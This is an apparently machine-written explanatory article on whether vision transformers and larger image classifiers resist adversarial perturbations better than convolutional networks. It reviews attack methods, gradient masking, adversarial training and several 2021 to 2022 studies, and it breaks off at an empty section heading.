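# Are vision transformers and larger vision models inherently more adversarially robust?

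## What adversarial robustness means and how the two kinds of network differ

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the network labels it wrongly. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such changes.

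Ordinary training does not reward that resistance, since it adjusts the weights only until the network labels unaltered pictures correctly. Researchers have nevertheless hoped that resistance might come as a by-product of a network's architecture or of its scale, meaning more parameters, more training data or longer ordinary training. The two architectures compared are the convolutional network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). The CNN, which dominated computer vision through the 2010s, builds its features by sliding small learned filters over an image. The ViT, introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another by self-attention. Early studies, including *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021), found the transformer more robust. Whether architecture, size or broad pretraining makes a network harder to fool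 when it has not been trained to resist attack depends a good deal on how hard the attacker tries.

### One image, two networks

Most of the relevant experiments use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network usually receives each photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. At each position on the image, it multiplies the values beneath it by those weights and sums the products, so its output is high where the image matches its pattern. ResNet-50, a standard CNN that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, starts with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. They move across the image two pixels at a time and produce 64 maps of 112 by 112 values. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in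 each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Stacks of blocks built around 3 by 3 filters follow, and the maps shrink to 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side while their number grows to 2,048. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

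Each filter responds only to its own neighbourhood, so two distant parts of the picture can influence each other only after many layers. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so if the cat moves to the right, the pattern of responses moves with it, a property called translation equivariance.

The ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) drops most of this. It cuts the 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into one vector, called a token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention alone does not account for where a patch lies, and puts an extra "class" token at the front of the sequence. It classifies the image from the final state of that class token.

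The tokens then pass through a series of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention mixes information between tokens, after which a small two-layer network processes every token separately. For self-attention, learned matrices turn each token $i$ into three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted sum of all the values:

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

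Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, and the softmax turns the row of dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. A ViT runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The Base model has 12 heads in each layer, with $d=64$.

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ bears on attacks because it affects the gradients they use. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer for language in *Attention Is All You Need*, pointed out that if the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d=64$, a typical dot product would then be around 8 in size, and the exponentials would put nearly all the weight on very few tokens. When attention is saturated in this way, a small change in the input hardly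 changes the weights, so the gradient through them almost vanishes. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued in *Give Me Your Attention* that saturated attention weakens standard attacks on trained vision transformers.

A single attention layer can connect any patch with any other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local, much like early convolutions. Because of this flexibility, ViTs need more training data. Trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they overtook the ResNets only after pretraining on datasets of 14 million to 300 million images. The models have three sizes, Base (86 million parameters), Large (307 million) and Huge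 (632 million). ViT-L/16, for example, is the Large model with patches 16 pixels wide.

The two families also overlap in design. Cutting an image into patches and mapping each one linearly is a convolution with a 16 by 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, added transformer-like features to a ResNet one at a time, including a patch-cutting first layer and larger 7 by 7 filters. The result, ConvNeXt, has no attention and matches comparable transformers in accuracy. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the plain ResNet-50 with a transformer's training recipe (more epochs, a different optimiser, heavier data augmentation), which raised its accuracy on ordinary images from 76.1% to 78.8%. A downloaded ViT and ResNet will often differ in training data and recipe as well as in design, so a difference in their robustness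 could come from any of these.

### The attacker's problem

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } i .$$

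The constraint is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ε around the image, which means that every colour value may change, but none by more than ε. Some attacks are constrained by other measures, such as $\ell_2$, which limits the Euclidean length of the change. A radius in one measure cannot be compared with a radius in another.

Papers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, while image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 4/255, about 0.0157, lets the attacker change each colour channel of each pixel by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A radius of 8/255 is about 0.031, and 1/255 is about 0.004. The attacker must also keep every value within the valid range, so a fully white pixel can only get darker.

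*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed the effect of such small changes to networks behaving too much like linear functions. As a toy example, suppose the score for the correct class were a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If an attacker moves every input by 4/255 in the harmful direction, each change lowers the score only slightly, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6.

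Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack, which is harder). The distinction matters somewhat on ImageNet, where some classes are very similar. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

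### Projected gradient descent and how it fails

Someone with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to push each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full step of size ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this method aims at speed and not at the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, with a correction after each:

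$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, the red value of 120 might rise to 121, 122, 123 and then 124. A fifth upward step would leave it at 124, and a change in the gradient's sign could lower it again. Attackers often start from a random point in the ball and repeat the run several times.

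Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that projected gradient descent (PGD) works well. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same. This suggests that perturbations with higher loss are hard to find with gradients, though it does not prove that none exist. The inference also assumes that the gradients are informative.

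Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead the attacker, so that a vulnerable network looks robust. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 1, so the probability of the correct class is about 0.73. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, so every adversarial example is still there. But the other class's probability is now about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer stores as zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero too. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started.

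Something similar happened with a real defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a network by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It classified 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy with ε = 0.031, its accuracy was still 79.67%, which would be a very strong result if it held. A combination of stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%. In a separate test, just dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

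Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs of masking. Three of them are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, that an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It is also a warning sign if robust accuracy doesn't fall as the radius grows, or if it stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. They studied nine defences from a 2018 conference. The designers had claimed robustness against fully informed attackers, but seven of the defences relied on misleading gradients. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

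### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluations would not depend on how well the evaluator had tuned PGD. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The second uses the same procedure with a loss based on ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves these ratios unchanged, so the trick described above no longer works. This attack targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. It changes the image at random, keeps the changes that help,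 and stops after 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The combination matters because an attack that works against one defence can fail against another. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, with 79.28% accuracy on clean images, FAB caused no additional errors, while Square Attack alone cut accuracy to 20.44% and the four together cut it to 18.50%. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

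Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that survives many attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound.

### What the attacker knows and may change

PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can send the network many queries and learn from its outputs, as Square Attack does. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This can work even when the two networks have different architectures and training data, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) calls transferability. Transfer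 attacks tend to be weaker than white-box attacks on the same target, so surviving them is weaker evidence of robustness. Shao and colleagues point out that transfer attacks can also be used to check for masked gradients.

The attacks described so far spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker instead picks a small region and may give its pixels any values, however conspicuous, while leaving the rest of the image untouched, much like putting a sticker on a road sign. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image, and exactly one token of a ViT/16 if it lines up with the grid. PGD still works, with the gradient step confined to the patch and pixel values allowed anywhere from 0 to 1. There is no reason to expect a network that does well against faint perturbations to do equally well against patches.

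### Adversarial training

The most dependable way to make a network robust is to attack it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the method as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem again, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. Each training step begins with a few PGD steps against the current network. The optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so each training step needs new ones. Every PGD step requires an additional forward and backward pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), for example, used only two attack steps at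 ε = 4/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training works by masking gradients. Their attacks succeeded on some images but did not refute the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their version of adversarial training. However, the protection is fairly specific, so a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can remain vulnerable under $\ell_2$ or another measure not used in its training.

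### Natural changes and the worst case

Images can also differ from the training data without an attacker, as when a camera blurs them, snow is falling, or a network trained on photographs is given drawings. Papers often call accuracy under such natural distribution shift "robustness" too, so it can be confused with resistance to attack.

Natural shift and adversarial robustness are measured differently. To test natural shift, a researcher replaces the usual test images with, say, foggy ones and averages the loss, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x',y)]$, over images $x'$ that were chosen without regard to the network. Adversarial robustness is instead the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image within the allowed perturbations, as in the formula for adversarial training. In the toy linear score above, the attacker's perturbation moved the score by 23.6. If each input instead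 moves up or down by the same 4/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is about 0.06, nearly 400 times smaller. Testing that classifier on random noise could therefore miss its vulnerability to attack.

Real networks are not linear, but Mądry and colleagues saw a related gap between adversarial and random changes in trained networks. The loss was considerably higher all along the line between two separate adversarial examples for the same image than at a random point in the attacker's ball. Fog is not random noise, and fog or blur often changes pixel values by far more than 4/255, so the altered image may lie outside that ball. A network could label 90% of foggy photographs correctly and still have an adversarial example within 4/255 of every one of them.

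## The 2021 measurements that favoured transformers

In 2021 several groups attacked the new vision transformers and reported that they were more robust than CNNs. Shao and colleagues published the fullest results, and their 2022 journal version added later networks such as ConvNeXt. They downloaded trained networks that other researchers had released and attacked each one on 1,000 ImageNet images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also shows each radius in levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

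| Network | ε = 0.001 (0.26 levels) | ε = 0.003 (0.77 levels) | ε = 0.005 (1.28 levels) | ε = 0.01 (2.55 levels) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% | 76.7% |
| Swin-S | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% |
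| ResNet50-32x4d | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| SEResNet50 | 21.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| VGG16 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |

The first five networks are transformers. Unlike the ViTs, Swin computes self-attention only within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. The last four are CNNs, including ResNet50-32x4d, a ResNet-50 variant that splits its filters into groups. At the smallest radius, ViT-S/16 keeps 48.1% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d keeps 13.2%, a difference far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 images. At the largest radius, one network classifies one image correctly and the others classify none.

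### The radii in pixel levels

Multiplying a radius by 255 converts it to levels, so the smallest radius, 0.001, is about a quarter of a level, and the largest, 0.01, is about two and a half levels. A red value of 120 can therefore move only between 119.745 and 120.255 at the smallest radius, and between 117.45 and 122.55 at the largest.

Almost all of ViT-S/16's advantage over ResNet50-32x4d is below one level. Its lead is 34.9 percentage points at a quarter of a level, 5.8 at three quarters, 0.5 at one and a quarter, and zero at two and a half.

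Changes that small are lost when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour value. The software rounds 120.255 back to 120 and does the same everywhere else, so the saved file is identical to the original picture. At 0.003, a value that has moved by 0.765 of a level rounds to a full level, so the saved picture differs from the original and may still fool the network. But its largest change is now 1/255 (about 0.0039), which is outside the radius of 0.003. The original is therefore the only 8-bit picture inside either of the two smaller radii. At 0.005 each value can move by one whole level, and at 0.01 by two. Three levels would exceed the radius of 0.01, so the attacker has to round 2.55 down.

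This reasoning applies to an attacker who alters a picture that already has whole-number pixel values and the network's input size. An attacker who edits a larger picture before the software shrinks it has a little more freedom. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so if the software keeps fractions, changing one pixel in four by one level changes the result by a quarter of a level.

The result at 0.001 thus applies mainly to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network. It does show that causing a wrong answer usually takes a larger change to the image for ViT-S/16 than for the CNNs. But it is weak evidence about security, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by one or two levels, which nobody would see, defeats both kinds of network on nearly every image.

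### Which networks the headline compares

In their list of main findings, Shao and colleagues compare a robust accuracy of 59.8% for transformers with 16.7% for CNNs, both under AutoAttack at 0.001. The transformer figure is for ViT-SAM-B/16, and the CNN figure is for VGG16, a design from 2014.

The two networks had very different training. VGG16 had ordinary training on ImageNet. ViT-SAM-B/16 also learned from ImageNet alone, but with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low even after the worst small change $e$ to those weights:

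$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(w+e)$$

SAM's objective has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image. Shao and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to this resemblance, but they didn't test a CNN trained with SAM. The networks also differ in size (87 million parameters for the transformer, 138 million for VGG16) and in clean accuracy. Another CNN, SEResNet50, reaches 21.6%, which is higher than the 16.7% used in the comparison. It is a ResNet-50 with an added module that reweights its feature maps, which Shao and colleagues count as a form of attention.

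How much training matters is visible within a single architecture. The paper has results for four versions of the Base transformer, which share their design except that one has an extra token. At 0.001 under AutoAttack their robust accuracies are:

- 20.4% for DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation
- 39.8% for ViT-B/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset
- 42.7% for the distilled DeiT-B, which also learned to imitate a CNN
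- 59.8% for ViT-SAM-B/16

The 39-point spread is wider than the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, and the lowest of the four falls just below SEResNet50. Shao and colleagues deliberately chose separately tuned checkpoints because one common recipe might suit some networks better than others. That is a reasonable way to compare the networks people actually download, but it can't show that the architecture causes the difference. Bai and colleagues raised this objection, and found similar robustness when they trained both families the same way.

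### Where PGD and AutoAttack disagree

The ranking also depends on the attack. Under PGD at 0.001, Swin-S keeps 40.0% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for ResNet50-32x4d. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S keeps only 7.9%, below the ResNet's 13.2%. ConvNeXt-S drops from 42.4% under PGD to 15.9% under AutoAttack, and DeiT-B from 46.6% to 20.4%.

ViT-S/16 loses much less at this radius, falling from 55.4% under PGD to 48.1% under AutoAttack. At 0.003, however, it falls from 24.6% to 6.0%. Its lead over ResNet50-32x4d at 0.003 is 21 points under PGD but about six under AutoAttack.

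Drops of this size mean that PGD, with the settings used, missed many adversarial examples. Masked gradients or a poorly chosen step size could explain this. The Swin result is also evidence that self-attention alone doesn't explain robustness, because Swin has self-attention in every block. Shao and colleagues suggest that confining attention to windows reduces robustness.

They also checked whether their attack on ViT-S/16 had stopped too early. They plotted the loss against the number of PGD steps at radii of 0.01 and 0.03. The loss levelled off at a much lower value than for ResNet18, so they concluded that insufficient optimisation was not the cause. But masked gradients would also keep the loss from rising, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000. The AutoAttack results are better evidence, since such scaling does not stop all four of its attacks.

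### Three other comparisons from 2021

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, measured the same decline on a finer scale. They ran 20-step PGD at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3 levels on images from a 2017 attack competition. At 0.3 levels, the attack success rate was 63.6% on ViT-B/16 and 86.3% on ResNet-50. The rates rose to 97.5% and 99.5% at one level, and to 99.9% and 100% at three levels.

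At 0.1 levels, some transformers did worse than the CNN: the attack's success rate was 44.9% on a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% on ResNet-50. Much of this reversal arises because Benz and colleagues count images that the network already got wrong as successes. That ViT mislabelled 20.8% of the unaltered images and ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.0%, so the attack added about 24 percentage points for the transformer and 29 for the CNN.

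They also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to look for the smallest change, measured in $\ell_2$, that would fool each model. The average size was modestly larger for ViT-B/16 (0.468) than for ResNet-50 (0.371), but only 0.335 for the ImageNet-only ViT-L/16. Benz and colleagues concluded that transformers were more robust overall, but cautioned that with public checkpoints it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture.

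In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) drew a similar conclusion, but their PGD results only partly support it. They removed differences in clean accuracy by using 1,000 images that all ten of their networks classified correctly. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, ViT-S/16 did best, but the ResNets were about level with ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. At 4/255, every network had an error rate between 98.4% and 100%, and a CNN had the lowest. ViT-S/16 also did best under AutoAttack when results were averaged over radii of 1, 2 and 4/255.

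In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) made the comparison that best controls for training data. They compared ViTs and ResNets pretrained on the same three datasets: ImageNet itself, ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. They attacked the models with FGSM and PGD on 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most one level. PGD took eight steps of an eighth of a level each, so a pixel value could reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step went the same way, which makes the attack fairly weak.

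When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers did better: ViT-B/16 kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD, while ResNet-101x1, a 101-layer ResNet, kept 2.0%. With ImageNet-21k pretraining the two were about equal, at 10.3% and 10.5%, and with JFT-300M the ResNet led by 8.1% to 5.4%. Two larger models, ViT-L/16 and a ResNet-101 three times as wide, were almost equal after JFT-300M pretraining, at 19.7% and 19.5%. Under the one-step FGSM attack, ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better than the corresponding transformers. The transformers' advantage is hard to attribute to architecture alone, because it disappeared when both families were pretrained on the same large dataset.

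### Size and clean pretraining

Shao and colleagues concluded that adding transformer blocks does not guarantee robustness. At a perturbation size of 0.001, the smaller ViT-S/16, with 8 layers and 49 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 39.8% for the 12-layer ViT-B/16.

The two networks in this pair may differ in training data as well as size. Shao and colleagues list ImageNet-21k pretraining for both. However, *Recent Changes*, a changelog for the timm model library, records "small" ViT weights with 77.86% accuracy on 21 October 2020, five days before it records any weights with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The nearly identical accuracy suggests that Shao and colleagues used these weights, in which case ViT-S/16 was probably trained on ImageNet alone. Shao and colleagues also report only 75.7% clean accuracy for ViT-B/16, while Benz and colleagues and Aldahdooh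 and colleagues both measured over 81%. The groups may have used different weights or prepared the images differently.

The DeiT family supports the same conclusion better because its models share a training recipe. At 0.001 under AutoAttack, the 6-million-parameter DeiT keeps 23.4%, the 22-million one 30.2% and the 87-million one 20.4%. Four Swin transformers, from 28 to 197 million parameters, keep 6.8%, 7.9%, 2.4% and 4.3%. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more robust at one level under their weaker attack, with diminishing returns beyond 300 million parameters for networks pretrained on JFT-300M.

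Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that larger pretraining sets of clean images improve robustness, but Shao and colleagues reported that they do not. Shao and colleagues' most closely matched comparison was between two CNNs of the same design, one of which was pretrained on 100 million extra photographs. The extra pretraining raised clean accuracy from 77.6% to 80.3% but cut robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.001 from 13.2% to 6.5%. They extended their conclusion to transformers, although they had no similarly matched pair of transformers to compare.

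The results behind the more favourable claim are mixed. As the pretraining set grew, ViT-L/16's accuracy under PGD rose from 13.0% to 16.2% and then 19.7%, while ViT-B/16's fell at each step. Benz and colleagues also saw mixed results, with a small gain for ViT-B/16 and a small loss for ResNet-50 at 0.3 levels. These results don't support a general rule that more clean data makes a network harder to attack.

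### Certified accuracy

All the results so far could change with a better attack. Shao and colleagues therefore also compared guarantees, using a method called denoised randomised smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, cleans each noisy copy with a separately trained denoiser, lets the network label every copy, and outputs the most frequent label. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

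$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the output. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the σ of 0.25 used in the study, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of about 0.32. The guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty, because the probabilities are estimates from samples.

At a radius of 0.4, the certified accuracy is 44.2% for ViT-S/16, 49.5% for DeiT-S, 31.4% for ResNet50 and 39.2% for ConvNeXt-S. For comparison with the earlier table, changing all 150,528 values by 0.001 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. A certificate at 0.4 therefore covers every perturbation of up to a quarter of a level per value, and no future attack can overturn it.

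However, the certificate applies to the whole system of noise, denoiser and voting, not to the network alone. Much of the gap also exists before any adversarial change. On noisy images after denoising, ViT-S/16 was right 64.8% of the time and ResNet50 47.8%, a gap of 17 points. The gap in certified accuracy is 13 points at radius 0.4 and 8 points at 0.8. Shao and colleagues also found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet. The transformer's certified lead may therefore reflect better accuracy under leftover random noise more than greater resistance to attack.

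### The frequency explanation

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies capture gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies capture edges and fine texture. Shao and colleagues argued that CNNs learn high-frequency patterns that correlate with the labels but mean little, and that attackers exploit these patterns. In their view, ViTs are more robust because they rely less on such patterns.

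To test the idea, they ran ordinary PGD, took the finished perturbation, and kept only some of its frequencies:

$$x_{\text{freq}}=x_0+\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}}-x_0)\odot M\big)$$

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns the perturbation into a 224 by 224 grid of frequency coefficients for each colour channel. The mask $M$ sets the unwanted ones to zero, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into pixel changes. The low-pass mask kept a 32 by 32 block of coefficients and the high-pass mask a 192 by 192 block.

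At a radius of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone left ViT-B/16 with 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d with 3.3%. The low-frequency part left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. So the difference between the two networks does come from the high frequencies. A hybrid that feeds ResNet features into a ViT also fits this explanation. Its clean accuracy of 84.0% was higher than ViT-B/16's, but it kept only 7.3% under the high-frequency part.

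However, PGD generated each perturbation without accounting for the filter, so the experiment shows which frequencies do the damage in an ordinary PGD attack, but not how well a network would resist an attack designed for low frequencies. The masks also kept very different shares of the coefficients, 2% for the low-pass mask and 73% for the high-pass mask.

Benz and colleagues filtered the unaltered images instead and got compatible results. CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when high frequencies were removed, while ViTs lost it faster when low frequencies were removed. Aldahdooh and colleagues gave a different explanation. They found that perturbations against ResNet were concentrated in the low frequencies while those against ViTs were spread over the whole spectrum, and they took the wider spread as the sign of robustness.

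Benz and colleagues also offered an explanation that concerns convolution more than attention. They trained a small CNN, a small fully connected network and a small ViT to distinguish two images, one of a vertical stripe and one of a horizontal stripe. A CNN recognises a stripe anywhere in an image, so the perturbation against it repeated the wrong stripe across the whole image. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded with a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 12.55 on the CNN, 25.06 on the fully connected network and 27.82 on the ViT. The fully connected network has no attention and was nearly as hard to fool as the ViT, which suggests that convolution is the weakness. The evidence is weak because the networks were trained on only two images, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

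### Attacks on phase instead of pixels

If transformers depend on low frequencies, an attacker should target those. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) built an attack that could do so in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. A Fourier transform describes an image by the strength (magnitude) and position (phase) of each wave. The attack changes the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels themselves to increase the network's loss while keeping the $\ell_2$ difference from the original image small. They tested it on two ResNets and several ViT, DeiT and Swin models. Most of the transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

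The pixel attack was the strongest against the ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets against pixel changes, but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. For the faintest changes, averaging roughly one level or less, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets against phase and magnitude attacks, and all the transformers were more robust against pixel attacks. Larger networks were more robust than smaller ones of the same family under all three attacks.

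Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to one band of frequencies. Attacking high frequencies alone worked very well against ResNet50 and worst against ViT-B. This supports the claim that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different frequencies, but it weakens the inference that transformers are more robust in general.

The phase result also casts doubt on the pixel attacks. A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, and the study measured the size of the change in the same way for both, so a perfectly optimised pixel attack would be at least as strong. The actual pixel attack did worse on ViTs, which means that it missed perturbations it could have produced. At least some of the robustness that transformers show against pixel attacks therefore reflects the difficulty of finding adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that the search may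 be difficult because the internal features of ViT-B and Swin-B change direction sharply as an image moves in a straight line along the pixel perturbation, so a step that looks useful at the start may not stay useful. They found that the features changed direction much less along the path of the phase attack.

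## Full-strength attacks and attacks carried between model families

The lead that transformers showed in 2021 was mostly under perturbations smaller than one pixel level. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allowed much larger perturbations. The limit was 0.031, or about 8 levels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 0.062, or about 16 levels, on ImageNet. The paper tested attacks on ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNet-style CNNs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The ViTs had the same pretraining, so comparing them with BiT removes one difference that weakened other comparisons.

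Each network faced six white-box attacks on 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini–Wagner, APGD and BPDA. PGD with momentum uses a running sum of past gradients to choose each step, and APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. BPDA targets defences with misleading gradients by replacing the layer that causes them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

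On ImageNet, all seven networks fell to 0% robust accuracy under the PGD, momentum, Carlini–Wagner and APGD attacks. They included a ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel inputs and 85.4% clean accuracy, and BiT-M-R152x4, a 152-layer CNN four times the usual width, with 85.3%. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 kept 1.2% under PGD and 5.9% under momentum, but APGD reduced it to 0%. The PGD setting was fairly restrictive, since its 20 steps added up to exactly the perturbation radius, as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' test.

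BPDA was weaker than PGD on every network, which is unsurprising because none of them has a layer that BPDA would need to replace. Where accuracy fell to zero, there is no apparent robustness that masked gradients could explain.

### How a single gradient step misleads

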